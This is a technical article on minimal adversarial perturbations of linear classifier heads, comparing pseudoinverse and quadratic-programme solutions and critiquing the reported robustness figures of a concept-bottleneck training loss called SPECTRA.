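| Method | Perturbation | Length | Class 2's lead over class 1 | Class 2's lead over class 3 |
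|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | (−4, −1) | 4.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Damping, λ = 0.1 | (−3.56, −0.50) | 3.60 | 0.13 | −0.41 |
| Truncation | (−1.92, 1.56) | 2.48 | 0.97 | −1.84 |

In this example, damping leaves class 3 ahead for every positive λ. A damped or truncated perturbation may therefore fail to change the predicted class, and evaluating the head at the new embedding shows whether it does.

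### Small singular values and rounding error

Damping and truncation are used because small singular values magnify errors. If an entry of g or a weight is slightly wrong, the component of the error along u_i is multiplied by 1/σ_i in δ. The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest positive one, measures how uneven this magnification is. It is about 5 in the example, which is harmless.

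Near-duplicate classes make the condition number much larger. If the rivals of class 2 were class 1 and a class with weight vector (1.9, 0), the rows of A would be (−2, 2) and (−1.9, 2). The singular values would be about 3.95 and 0.051, so the condition number would be 78. An error of 0.01 in the gaps could move the answer by 0.2. The condition number may be far larger in a head with hundreds of classes, some of them close synonyms.

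Rounding may turn a singular value that should be exactly zero into something like 10⁻¹⁶, whose reciprocal would dominate the result. Software therefore treats singular values below a tolerance as zero. MATLAB's pinv function sets this tolerance to the product of the largest singular value, the larger dimension of the matrix and the machine precision, which is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. For the 14 × 312 matrix, the tolerance is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the largest singular value. This removes rounding errors and keeps weak but real directions such as the one in the example. A tolerance high enough to remove real directions changes the problem and may change the label.

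The formula with (AAᵀ)⁻¹ is poorly suited to numerical computation because forming AAᵀ squares every singular value, and therefore the condition number. *Issues with the normal equations*, an online teaching notebook, demonstrates this with a random 5 × 5 matrix and the closely related product AᵀA. The condition number rises from about 60,000 to 3.6 billion. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, and the number of digits lost is roughly the base-10 logarithm of the condition number, so the loss grows from about five digits to nearly ten.

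The same notebook has a 3 × 2 matrix A with rows (1, 1), (e, 0) and (0, e). Its columns are independent for any nonzero e. But AᵀA has 1 + e² on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, and when e = 10⁻¹⁰, the computer rounds 1 + e² to 1. The computed product then has no inverse, because rounding removed the information that distinguished the two columns before the solver started.

Routines based on the SVD or the QR factorisation avoid forming the product. The QR factorisation writes a matrix as one with perpendicular unit columns times a triangular one. It takes less computation than the SVD and works well when the matrix has full rank. The SVD shows the weak directions, so it is the better choice when near-duplicate classes are likely. Higham adds that computing the pseudoinverse itself is usually unnecessary, since a least-squares solver can return A†g directly.

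The SVD takes little computation for a head of this size. Sridhar gives the running time as proportional to CK², but when there are fewer classes than features, a standard SVD takes time proportional to KC², which is about 20 times less for 15 classes and 312 concepts. The matrix A depends only on the target and the weights, not on the embedding, so one factorisation per target is enough for a whole dataset.

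## Does the pseudoinverse give the smallest move when the target must beat every class?

Usually it doesn't. The problem to solve is

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to Aδ ≥ g,

with one inequality per rival. This is a quadratic programme, because the quantity to minimise is quadratic and the constraints are linear. (The ½ only makes the derivatives tidier.) Geometrically, the solution moves h to the nearest point of the target's region. The pseudoinverse solves Aδ = g instead, although Sridhar presents A†g as a closed-form solution of the programme.

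If the equations have an exact solution, A†g also satisfies the inequalities. The target then ties for first place, and the length of A†g is an upper bound on the true minimum. The pairwise length is a lower bound. In the example with h = (4, 1) and target 2, the upper bound is 4.123, the lower bound is 2.121, and the true minimum is 3.479.

### Giving away a lead

An entry of g is negative when the target already outscores the corresponding rival class. Solving the equation would shrink that lead to exactly zero, which the inequality does not require.

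At h = (4, 1), the target, class 3, trails class 1 by 0.5 and leads class 2 by 5.5, so g = (0.5, −5.5). The shortest flip, (−0.1, 0.3), closes the gap to class 1 and leaves class 3 ahead of class 2 by 5.2. The pseudoinverse step, (−4, −1), is 13 times as long, and nearly all of the extra length comes from removing class 3's lead over class 2.

With class 1 as the target, the smallest move is zero because class 1 is already the label, but the pseudoinverse still returns (−4, −1).

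| Target | Pairwise step against class 1 | True minimum | Pseudoinverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | – | 0 | 4.123 |
| Class 2 | 2.121 | 3.479 | 4.123 |
| Class 3 | 0.316 | 0.316 | 4.123 |

### Why every target gets the same step

The last column is constant because the equations don't depend on the target in any real sense. Write x = h + δ for the embedding after the move. The equation for rival k is

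(w_t − w_k)·δ = (w_k − w_t)·h + a_k − a_t,

and moving the terms in h to the left gives

w_t·x + a_t = w_k·x + a_k.

If this holds for every k, all the logits are equal at x, so x lies in the set of embeddings where all classes tie. This set doesn't depend on the target t. When it isn't empty, A†g is the shortest step into it, so A†g is also the same for every target.

Without biases, the set consists of the vectors perpendicular to every difference between two class vectors. It contains the zero vector, so an exact solution always exists. Subtracting from h its projection onto the span of the class differences gives the nearest point in the set, so the step A†g is minus that projection. The step removes everything in the embedding that the head uses to tell classes apart, so softmax then gives each of the C classes a probability of 1/C. In the example, the class differences span the whole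 plane, so the step is −h and the embedding becomes zero.

Adding a safety margin ε to every entry of g separates the endpoints for different targets only slightly. Each target finishes ε above all its rivals, which still tie with one another. With ε = 0.25, the endpoints for classes 1, 2 and 3 are (−0.0625, −0.1875), (−0.1875, −0.0625) and (0.25, 0.25), all close to the origin. The pseudoinverse steps have lengths 4.23, 4.32 and 3.82, whereas the true step to class 3 with this margin has length 0.474. The pseudoinverse lengths differ between targets only because of ε, so the shortest one is not a reliable guide to the nearest class.

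### A test for when the pseudoinverse is right

Suppose the rows of A are linearly independent. Then A†g = Aᵀz, where z = (AAᵀ)⁻¹g has one entry per rival, and z_k is the coefficient of w_t − w_k in the step. A†g is the true minimum exactly when no entry of z is negative.

One direction follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. Let δ be any perturbation that satisfies the inequalities. If z has no negative entry, multiplying each inequality by its z_k and adding them up gives

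(A†g)·δ = z·(Aδ) ≥ z·g = ‖A†g‖².

The left side is at most ‖A†g‖ ‖δ‖, so δ can't be shorter than A†g.

For the other direction, the squared length of A†g is g·(AAᵀ)⁻¹g, and its derivative with respect to g_k is 2z_k. If z_k is negative, slightly increasing g_k, the required lead over class k, makes the step shorter. The new step still satisfies the original inequalities, so A†g wasn't the shortest.

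In the example with target 2, z = (−1.75, 5), with the entry for class 1 first and the entry for class 3 second. The test fails because of class 1. If we require class 2 to beat class 1 by s instead of tying with it, the squared length becomes

17 − 3.5s + 0.625s²,

which falls until s = 2.8 and reaches 12.1 there. The square root of 12.1 is 3.479. The step is (−3.3, 1.1), and it moves h to (0.7, 2.1), where the logits are 1.4, 4.2 and 4.2.

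This is 5.5 · (−1.5, 0.5) / 2.5, the pairwise step against class 3. The attacker wants to remove the class 1 label, but class 3 determines how far the embedding has to move.

The pseudoinverse step passes the test at some other embeddings, such as h = (−2, −1), where the logits are −4, −2 and −4.5. For target 3, g = (0.5, 2.5) and z = (1.25, 1.75). Both entries of z are positive, so the step (2, 1) to the origin is the true minimum. Class 3's wedge opens towards the upper right, so its nearest point to h is its corner at the origin, where all the classes tie.

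In general, the test passes when h equals the nearest all-ties point plus a sum of non-negative multiples of the vectors w_k − w_t. In the example, the embeddings that pass form a cone with its tip at the origin. The cone is 127° wide for target 3, covering 35% of all directions, but covers only 7% for target 2, whose region is much wider.

If the rows of A are linearly dependent, z is not unique. When Aδ = g still has an exact solution, A†g is the true minimum if at least one non-negative choice of weights produces it. When there is no exact solution, A†g may not satisfy the inequalities. The least-squares step in the earlier four-class example failed to satisfy them and left class 2 in third place. The correct step there is still (−3.3, 1.1), because the added class has a logit of only 1.63 at (0.7, 2.1), so its inequality holds.

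### Finding the rivals that matter

When the test fails, the calculation has to treat some rivals as inequalities and others as equations. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe a minimum under inequality constraints, determine which are which. They come from the Lagrangian

½‖δ‖² − λ·(Aδ − g),

which attaches a multiplier λ_k to each rival. Setting its derivative with respect to δ to zero gives δ = Aᵀλ. The step is optimal when, in addition,

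- Aδ ≥ g, so the target at least ties with every rival;
- λ ≥ 0, so no rival contributes a backward step;
- λ_k = 0 for every rival that the target beats by more than the required amount.

These conditions are necessary and sufficient because the problem is convex and its constraints are linear. Replacing z with λ in the Cauchy–Schwarz argument above proves sufficiency.

Let S be the set of rivals with positive multipliers. All of them tie with the target at the solution, so the shortest step is A_S†g_S, where A_S and g_S keep only the rows for S. Applying the pseudoinverse to every rival imposes constraints that the shortest step doesn't need. S changes with the embedding h, so no single matrix gives the shortest step for all embeddings.

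Substituting δ = Aᵀλ into the Lagrangian produces the dual problem:

maximise g·λ − ½‖Aᵀλ‖² subject to λ ≥ 0.

The dual problem constrains only the signs of the multipliers. For any non-negative multipliers λ with Aᵀλ ≠ 0, every valid step has length at least g·λ / ‖Aᵀλ‖. Putting all the weight on one rival makes this bound equal to the pairwise distance for that rival. The distance to a chosen target is therefore at least the largest of its pairwise distances, whereas the distance to the nearest change of label is the smallest of the predicted class's pairwise distances.

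For target 2 at (4, 1), the largest pairwise distance is 3.479, which equals the length of the smallest move that beats every class. For target 3 at (−2, −1), the largest pairwise distance is 1.581, well below the true minimum of 2.236, because the constraints from both rival classes bind at the smallest move.

Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *JMA*, derive a dual of this kind for a linearised network and treat it as a non-negative least-squares problem, for which there are several numerical solvers. Many of these are active-set methods, which build up S one rival at a time:

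1. Start with δ = 0 and no rivals in S.
2. Evaluate the head at h + δ. If no rival outscores the target, stop. Otherwise, add the rival with the largest lead to S.
3. Solve the equations for the rivals in S alone.
4. If this makes a multiplier negative, move from the old multipliers towards the new ones until the first reaches zero, remove that rival from S and solve again. Then return to step 2.

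Each round improves the dual objective, so no set S repeats and the method finishes after finitely many rounds, provided a solution exists and the rows in S stay independent.

In the example, the method first adds class 1, which has the largest lead, and takes the pairwise step to (2.5, 2.5). Class 3 now leads by 2.5, so the method adds it to S. Solving for both rivals gives the multipliers (−1.75, 5). As the multipliers move from (0.75, 0) toward these values, the one for class 1 reaches zero, so the method drops class 1. It then solves for class 3 alone and obtains a multiplier of 2.2 and the step (−3.3, 1.1). No rival outscores class 2 at the new embedding, so the method stops.

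A coordinate-wise solver, the kind Tondi and colleagues use, is simpler still. It goes through the rivals in turn, changing each one's multiplier by that rival's current lead over the target divided by ‖w_t − w_k‖². This is the pairwise step for that rival, reversed if the target is ahead. If the change would make the multiplier negative, the solver sets it to zero.

| Rival visited | Rival's lead before | Rival's multiplier after | δ after |
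|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 6 | 0.75 | (−1.5, 1.5) |
| Class 3 | 2.5 | 1 | (−3, 2) |
| Class 1 | −4 | 0.25 | (−2, 1) |
| Class 3 | 2 | 1.8 | (−3.2, 1.4) |
| Class 1 | −3.2 | 0 | (−2.7, 0.9) |
| Class 3 | 1 | 2.2 | (−3.3, 1.1) |

Without the stop at zero, the same procedure would converge to the pseudoinverse step, (−4, −1).

*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) uses a quadratic programme to find an embedding for which an image network ranks chosen classes at the top in a chosen order. With five classes and the list 2, 3, 1, for example, class 2 must outscore class 3, class 3 must outscore class 1, and class 1 must outscore classes 4 and 5. A list with one class gives the all-class problem. Each of these score gaps must be at least 0.2, and the solver handles many images at once on a graphics processor. The attack then adjusts the pixels to bring the image's embedding closer to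 the solution.

The QuadAttacK paper criticises an earlier attack, adversarial distillation, for targeting a complete probability distribution, which also imposes an order on the classes outside the list. Aδ = g is the same kind of unnecessary constraint. On ResNet-50, with lists of ten classes and 60 optimisation steps, the earlier attack succeeded in 10.0% of trials on average and QuadAttacK in 99.8%. With a single target and 30 steps, both succeeded in 99.9%. Unnecessary constraints may matter more as lists get longer, but the two attacks also differ in other ways, and neither uses the pseudoinverse.

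### How much too long the step can be

One reference case is a symmetrical head with no biases, whose C class vectors have length one and sit at the corners of a regular simplex centred on the origin. Very long training tends to approach this arrangement. The dot product of any two different class vectors is −1/(C − 1). If the embedding equals the predicted class's vector, h = w_y, then class y has a logit of 1 and every other class has a logit of −1/(C − 1). The target therefore trails y by C/(C − 1) and ties with all the remaining classes.

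The squared distance between two class vectors is 2C/(C − 1), so the pairwise step is ½(w_t − w_y), with length √(C / (2(C − 1))). It ends halfway between w_y and w_t, where y and t tie and every other class scores lower, so the pairwise step is the true minimum.

The pseudoinverse step is −h, which has length 1. It is too long by a factor of

√(2(C − 1) / C).

The factor is 1 for two classes, 1.15 for three and 1.34 for ten, and it approaches √2 as the number of classes grows. The entries of z are 1 − 1/C for class y and −1/C for every other rival, so the test fails when there are three or more classes.

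In this case the target starts with no lead to lose. The shortest step creates a lead over the C − 2 bystanders, because moving towards w_t raises the target's logit relative to theirs as well. The equations rule out this lead, so the pseudoinverse step must be longer to prevent it.

The factor has no upper limit in general. At h = (4, 1.3), class 1 leads class 3 by 0.05 and the boundary between them is 0.032 away, but the pseudoinverse step is 4.21 long, about 133 times that distance. As an embedding approaches the target's region away from the all-ties point, the true distance shrinks to zero but the pseudoinverse length doesn't. The relative error is therefore largest for the most fragile decisions, which are the most important ones to find when measuring robustness.

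### Classes that no embedding can reach

The quadratic programme may also have no solution. Suppose we add a fourth class to the example with weight vector (1.2, 1.2) and no bias. This vector equals 0.3w₁ + 0.3w₂ + 0.4w₃, so the fourth logit is always the same weighted average of the other three. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the fourth logit can never be strictly the largest. It ties for largest only at the origin, where all four logits are zero.

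With ε = 0, the programme has exactly one valid step, −h, which the pseudoinverse returns. With any positive ε, no step is valid, but the pseudoinverse still returns a vector. It moves every embedding to (0.294ε, 0.294ε), where classes 1 and 2 have logits of 0.588ε, class 3 has 0.882ε and class 4 has 0.706ε. Class 4 trails class 3 by 0.18ε, so increasing the margin ε widens the gap.

Evaluating the head at the new embedding shows that the step has failed, but not whether a better step exists. We can use the multipliers to check. If we weight the three inequalities by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and add them, the terms in δ cancel and leave 0 ≥ ε, which is false, so no valid step exists. Whenever no valid step exists, some set of non-negative weights gives such a contradiction, and the dual objective can therefore grow without limit.

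Such a class can win if it has a large enough bias. With a bias of 0.1, class 4 wins inside a small triangle with corners at (−0.25, −0.25), (0.25, 0.083) and (0.083, 0.25). In general, a class can't win outright if its weight vector is a weighted average of other classes' vectors and its bias is no larger than the same average of their biases. If the rows of A are linearly independent, the target can always win, because for any set of leads we choose, some step produces it. The rows can't be independent when the number of classes exceeds the number of features plus one.

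Unreachable classes are plausible in language models because their heads score tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) using far fewer features. Demeter and colleagues (2020) found signs of them in small models, using an approximate test that ignored biases. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed an exact test that uses a linear programme to find the largest ball that fits inside a token's region, with every feature restricted to values between −100 and 100. If no ball of positive size fits, the token can never be the top prediction within that range.

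The linear programme was too slow to run on whole vocabularies, so a faster search was run first. It starts at the token's own weight vector. If another token scores higher there, the search reflects the point across the boundary between the two tokens, a move of twice the pairwise step, and checks again. If 2,500 reflections fail, the linear programme is used for that token.

None of the seven language models tested, including BERT and GPT-2, had unreachable tokens, and the search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of 143 translation models, 13 had unreachable tokens, and all 13 came from the same family of 32 models. Most of the affected tokens were single characters or garbled fragments. Only two were recognisable word stems, "erecti" and a capitalised Russian form of "preliminary", and the models could spell those words in other ways.

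*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports running the same code on two more language models and finding no unreachable tokens in either. The models in both studies are small by current standards, but more features should make unreachable tokens rarer. Grivas and colleagues tested random weights with 10,000 classes and no longer expected any unreachable classes beyond about 30 features.

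*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) concludes from a theoretical result that, with suitable weights, a language model can rank any token first even if it has few features. With two features, for instance, we can place any number of class vectors around a circle, and each class then wins in its own direction. Training may not find such an arrangement, so a particular trained head still needs to be checked for unreachable classes.

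### When several labels can be on at once

Unreachable outputs are far more common in multi-label classification, where a classifier can assign several labels to the same input. Each label has its own logit and applies when that logit is positive, so producing a chosen combination means satisfying one linear inequality per label. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n labels, and a head with few features can't produce most of them.

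Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023), in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck*, use a classical formula to count the reachable ones. For n labels, K features, no biases and weights in general position, the number is

2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, K−1)],

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. With three labels and two features, this gives 6 of the 8 combinations. A bias for each label raises the number to 7, but not to 8.

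The missing combinations can occur in real data. A head with 50 features that assigned 8,921 medical codes to clinical records could never output the exact combination of seven codes in one real test case. Some test cases remained unreachable even with 200 features. One remedy is to build the weight matrix from sines and cosines in a way that guarantees every combination of up to k active labels is reachable, if the head has at least 2k + 1 features.

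In *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2019) also replaced inequalities with equations. Their early attack on multi-label classifiers adapted DeepFool to change some of an image's labels while holding others fixed. They linearised the network around the current image, then solved the equations with a pseudoinverse. They reasoned that the equations have infinitely many solutions because an image has far more pixels than labels.

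This choice needlessly changes the logits of labels that should stay as they are, just as the single-label version needlessly changes the target's existing leads. Suppose two labels depend on separate features, each with a weight of 1. The first has a logit of −1 and should switch on, and the second has a logit of 5 and should stay on. The shortest step has length 1 and doesn't change the second logit. The equations bring both logits to exactly zero, which takes a step of length √26, or about 5.1, and leaves the second label at the threshold for switching off.

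Song and colleagues warned that their algorithm might not find the optimal perturbation and might not converge. They capped it at 20 rounds and kept the attempt that satisfied the most constraints. In one experiment on 1,000 photographs with 20 possible labels, each attack had to change two labels and leave the other 18 unchanged. They compared the algorithm with another of their attacks, which penalises only violated inequalities, so a label that is already correct adds no penalty.

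| Task | Attack | Root-mean-square pixel change (scale 0–255) | Intended label changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 2 labels, hold 18 | Pseudoinverse | 11.07 | 71% |
| Change 2 labels, hold 18 | Penalty | 2.45 | 5% |
| Change all 20 labels | Pseudoinverse | 19.23 | 92% |
| Change all 20 labels | Penalty | 9.19 | 55% |

The pseudoinverse attack's distortion was about 4.5 times the penalty attack's in the first task and about 2.1 times in the second. The larger ratio in the first task fits the equations, since that task has 18 correct labels to disturb. But the pseudoinverse attack also did worse in the second task, which has no labels to hold, so the equations probably don't explain the whole gap. The penalty attack may also have benefited from running for up to 1,000 iterations at each of ten penalty settings. In addition, the pseudoinverse algorithm as printed adds the whole accumulated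 perturbation to the image in each round instead of just the new part, which would inflate the distortion if the code did the same.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, point out that the method doesn't directly solve the stated problem and that its greedy search may produce large perturbations. Tondi and colleagues say its distortions are often very large, and they left it out of their experiments because of earlier results, not new measurements. They also note that it uses the network's final scores instead of its logits, which makes it more likely to stall where the gradients are close to zero.

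*Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming* (2020) instead kept an inequality for each label's loss while minimising the largest change to any pixel. Its abstract reports significantly smaller distortions than those of existing multi-label attacks. Even with the inequalities, the attack failed on every image when Tondi and colleagues later tried to use it to change five randomly chosen labels out of 20.

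## What happened when these formulas were used to measure and train a concept-based classifier?

Sridhar applied the pairwise step and the pseudoinverse step to a concept bottleneck model that identifies birds. Sridhar first used the formulas to measure how far the concept values have to move before the predicted species changes, then built them into a training loss, called SPECTRA, that rewards a longer move. Training with SPECTRA raised the computed distance from 0.46 to about 49 million. Every concept value lies between 0 and 1, so a boundary between species that the model still tells apart cannot be that far away.

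### The model and its attackability score

The photographs show 15 species from CUB-200, and each of the model's 312 concepts is a yes-or-no attribute in that dataset. The feature extractor is a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Caltech, which hosts CUB-200, warns that some of the dataset's pictures are also in ImageNet, so the accuracies may be slightly too high.

Sridhar's algorithm computes both steps for a given target and returns the pseudoinverse step, with the pairwise step as a faster option. Sridhar doesn't say which step produced the published distances, or how large a safety margin ε those distances included.

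An image's distance is the length of the shortest step to any of the other 14 species. The image's attackability is the reciprocal of that distance, so an image at distance 0.5 scores 2 and one at distance 20 scores 0.05. SPECTRA adds −λ_s log(1 + distance²) to the usual losses for concepts and species, where λ_s is a weight.

| λ_s | Distance | Average attackability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
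| 0 | 0.46 | 2.196 | 72.2% |
| 0.004 | 0.58 | 1.736 | 77.3% |
| 0.075 | 0.84 | 1.189 | 73.3% |
| 0.079 | 1.97 | 0.507 | 70.7% |
| 0.083 | 14.30 | 0.070 | 70.2% |
| 0.092 | 236.07 | 0.004 | 60.2% |
| 0.1 | 4,249.58 | 0.000 | 61.6% |
| 0.3 | 49,129,937 | 0.000 | 54.9% |
| 1 | 36,764,692 | 0.000 | 46.0% |

Sridhar describes the distance column as a mean length, but its entries match the reciprocal of the average attackability, within rounding, which makes them harmonic means. A harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest distances. For two images at distances 0.1 and 10, the ordinary mean is 5.05 and the harmonic mean is 0.20. Nearly every image must therefore have a large computed distance, because a few extreme images couldn't produce the large values in the column.

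Sridhar recommends λ_s = 0.083, where the distance jumps from 1.97 to 14.30, and calls the jump a phase transition. The abstract pairs a distance of "over 4,200" with an accuracy loss of 2.2%. In the table, that distance comes with a loss of 10.6 percentage points, and the row that loses 2.0 points has a distance of 14.30. The text also gives a baseline attackability of 3.8 instead of 2.196 and, at λ_s = 0.092, a distance of over 4,000 instead of 236. The paper may mix figures from different training runs.

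The small accuracy differences could be due to chance. *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks* (2023) uses a 15-species subset with 837 images, and *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives a standard split that reserves about half the dataset for testing. With roughly 410 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

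### Distances that don't fit in the cube

A vector of 312 values between 0 and 1 is a point in a 312-dimensional cube, where the most distant points are opposite corners, √312 ≈ 17.7 apart. If the head gives a different label at some point in the cube, the straight line from an image's concept vector to that point crosses a boundary, so the nearest boundary is at most 17.7 away. Every correctly classified image therefore has an attackability of at least 1/17.7, or 0.057.

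At λ_s = 0.1, the model classifies 61.6% of the images correctly. Even if the misclassified images contributed nothing, the average attackability would have to be at least 0.616 × 0.057 ≈ 0.035. The published distance implies about 0.0002, roughly 150 times less. The implied average is also below the corresponding minimum at λ_s = 0.092, 0.3 and 1, but not at 0.083 or lower.

Sridhar doesn't make this check, which is an inference from the published table. It assumes that ε is negligible and that the distances and the accuracy come from the same points in the cube. But SPECTRA's training algorithm computes distances at the annotators' concept values, while the accuracy depends on the predicted ones. The figures probably still fail the check, because the annotated values lie in the same cube. If the classifier predicts a species at one point of the cube but not at another, every point of the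 cube is within 17.7 of a boundary between that species and some other.

The limit applies to Sridhar's model because it squashes the concept scores before passing them to the head. It doesn't hold for all concept bottleneck models, because in two of the three training schemes that Koh and colleagues compared, the head receives unbounded scores.

A similar check is standard for attacks on inputs. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes checking that attacks always succeed once the permitted perturbation is large enough. An attacker who can move anywhere in the concept cube can replace an example's concept values with those of another species.

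Even a distance of 14.30 looks doubtful, because two corners of the cube that far apart would differ in 204 of the 312 attributes. The dataset's technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, sorts the attributes into 28 groups of alternatives, such as 15 belly colours. If every bird had one attribute per group, two birds could differ in at most 56 attributes and be at most 7.5 apart. The average attackability at 70.2% accuracy would then be at least 0.094, more than the published 0.070. With two attributes per group, the minimum would be 0.066, which is just low enough to allow the published value.

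### How the formula can grow without making the model safer

Shrinking the weights while keeping the biases fixed can increase the computed distance. Suppose a model has one concept c and two species, and the score for species 1 exceeds the score for species 2 by 0.5 − wc. One bird of species 1 has c = 0, and one bird of species 2 has c = 1.

| Weight w | Boundary at c = | Distance for bird 1 | Distance for bird 2 | Correct labels |
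|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 2 of 2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 500 | 499 | 1 of 2 |

Once w falls below 0.5, the boundary leaves the range of possible concept values and the model classifies every bird as species 1. Both computed distances keep growing, and SPECTRA rewards them, including the one for the misclassified bird.

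Sridhar's model can't have collapsed this far, because its accuracy never fell below 46%. With 15 equally common species, a model that always predicted the same label would be right about 7% of the time. Some boundaries must therefore have stayed inside the cube while the computed distances grew.

A single pair of species could produce this result when distance is measured with the pseudoinverse. As the previous section showed, the pseudoinverse step ends where all the classes tie, not at the nearest boundary. If two species have biases that differ by 1 and weight vectors 0.0002 apart, every point where they tie is at least 4,980 from the cube. The constraint matrix A is then nearly singular, and every image gets a pseudoinverse distance of at least 4,980, even if the boundaries between the other 13 species haven't moved.

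Alternatively, the code may not have taken the minimum over targets. Sridhar's definition of attackability includes this minimum, but the formula for the training loss doesn't specify a target. If the code measured every image against one species that the head never predicts, even the pairwise distances could be enormous. Random targets wouldn't have this effect, because an accuracy of 61.6% requires about ten species to have the highest score somewhere in the cube, and the boundary between any two of those species passes through the cube.

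The margin ε could also be responsible. In the one-concept example with w = 1 and ε = 0.1, the step for bird 1 has length 0.6. Multiplying the weight and bias by 0.001 leaves the boundary at c = 0.5 but raises the length to 100.5, because the margin is now much larger than the logits. Rescaling like this would preserve the accuracy however large the distance became.

The published figures are not enough to tell which of these happened, and a programming error is also possible. The reported "sparsity loss" fell from 0.946 to 0.008 as λ_s rose to 1, which hints that the weights shrank. Sridhar gives no formula for this loss and takes the fall to mean that fewer concepts were active.

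SPECTRA's loss does not limit this growth. At large distances, each tenfold increase lowers the total loss by 4.6λ_s. Giving all 15 species equal probability produces a classification loss of only log 15 ≈ 2.7, while a distance of 49 million at λ_s = 0.3 subtracts 10.6 from the total loss. For any positive λ_s, the loss has no minimum, because shrinking the weights while keeping the biases unequal can lower it indefinitely.

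The loss is not convex in the head's weights and biases, although Sridhar relies on convexity to argue that training must converge. The distance term peaks when a point lies exactly on a boundary and decreases on either side of it. When the weights are small enough, this peak is too sharp for the classification loss to offset.

Sridhar also derives a lower bound on the average squared distance and describes it as a guarantee that robustness grows exponentially with λ_s. The bound also depends on the value of the distance term after training, so λ_s alone does not guarantee any robustness. If every computed distance were 14.30 at λ_s = 0.083, the bound would guarantee a root-mean-square distance of only 0.50.

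### Earlier losses with a limit

Researchers had already trained networks to increase distances and had run into some of these problems. In *Deep Defense*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018) rewarded the length of the perturbation that DeepFool finds, relative to the length of the image. When the reward grew in proportion to this relative length, images that were already far from a boundary dominated it, and accuracy suffered. The researchers switched to a reward that levels off, and they reversed its sign for misclassified images, which should move towards the boundary. On a ResNet for ImageNet, the relative length rose by about half, from 0.00163 to 0.00243, with no loss of accuracy.

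Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, used the pairwise distance with gradients in place of weight vectors. Their loss gives no further benefit for increasing an image's distance beyond a chosen target, and it counts the distance of a misclassified image as negative. In the one-concept example, it would add no penalty for bird 1 at distance 500 and a large penalty for bird 2 at 499. To save computation, they treated the denominator as a constant when calculating weight updates, so the updates did not directly push to shrink it. Sridhar's updates include its derivative.

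In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained on the shortest successful input perturbation that an attack could find, rather than using a closed-form distance.

### What the study supports, and how to check the rest

The baseline result is plausible. Changing one concept from 0 to 1 is a move of length 1, more than twice the reported distance of 0.46. Spread evenly over all 312 concepts, a move of 0.46 would change each by 0.026. If Sridhar used the pseudoinverse, the true distance without limits on the concept values is even shorter, so the finding that small concept changes can flip the label would still hold.

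In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) edited concepts inside an image generator and classified the resulting pictures, so each edit corresponded to an actual image. In attacks on generated bird pictures, a concept bottleneck model was less robust than a standard classifier to changes in the concepts, but more robust to changes in the generator's random input. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), researchers were attacking such models through their inputs by 2023, removing or introducing concepts while keeping the label unchanged, although Sridhar calls the concept layer a previously unexplored target.

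SPECTRA may also have produced a real improvement at small values of λ_s. At λ_s = 0.079, the distance is 1.97, which is about four times the baseline and passes the cube test, while accuracy drops by 1.5 points. But a nearly singular A or an oversized margin could inflate this distance too.

Solving a quadratic programme for each image and rival species, with every concept value kept between 0 and 1, would settle the question in concept space. Neither closed form enforces these limits. Suppose two concepts are both at 0, the gap is 0.5 and the weight difference is (−1, 1). The pairwise step is (−0.25, 0.25), with length 0.354, but the first concept can't go below 0. The shortest permitted step is (0, 0.5), with length 0.5. If no point within these limits has a different label, the programme has no solution, but the closed forms may still return a distance of 4,000.

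Robustness to changes in the photographs needs separate tests. Sridhar argues that concept-level robustness carries over to the pixels, and shows two attacked photographs, both of albatrosses, in which the baseline model changed its label and the SPECTRA model didn't, but gives no success rates. The closed form takes the same time to compute however long the step is, so a large distance doesn't make an attack "computationally infeasible", as Sridhar claims it does.

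Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) show in *Does simple trump complex?* why robustness needs to be tested with several kinds of attack. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 with versions of Elsayed and colleagues' loss. The best version was 49.26% accurate against APGD-CE, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, but 0.13% accurate against all four together. DyART, a more elaborate method that searches for points on the decision boundary and concentrates on the smallest distances to it, was about 33% accurate in both tests. On unaltered images, DyART's accuracy was 72.81%, compared with 89.24% for ordinary training.

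## Can a change in the embedding be produced by a change in the input?

An attacker usually controls a network's input x, not its embedding h = φ(x), where φ is the feature extractor. A step δ that flips the linear head's label is useful to the attacker only if some permitted input has the embedding h + δ, or another embedding on the same side of the boundary. A limit on how fast φ can change gives a minimum length for the input change needed, and the derivatives of φ at x give an estimate of its actual length.

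### A guaranteed minimum

The feature extractor is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance s never moves the embedding by more than Ls. An embedding change of length r therefore needs an input change of at least r/L, which Sridhar states as a proposition. The distance from h to the boundary with class t is gap / ‖w_t − w_y‖, so class t can't overtake the predicted class y under any input change shorter than

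gap / (L‖w_t − w_y‖).

The smallest of these values over all rivals is a certified radius: no shorter input change can alter the label.

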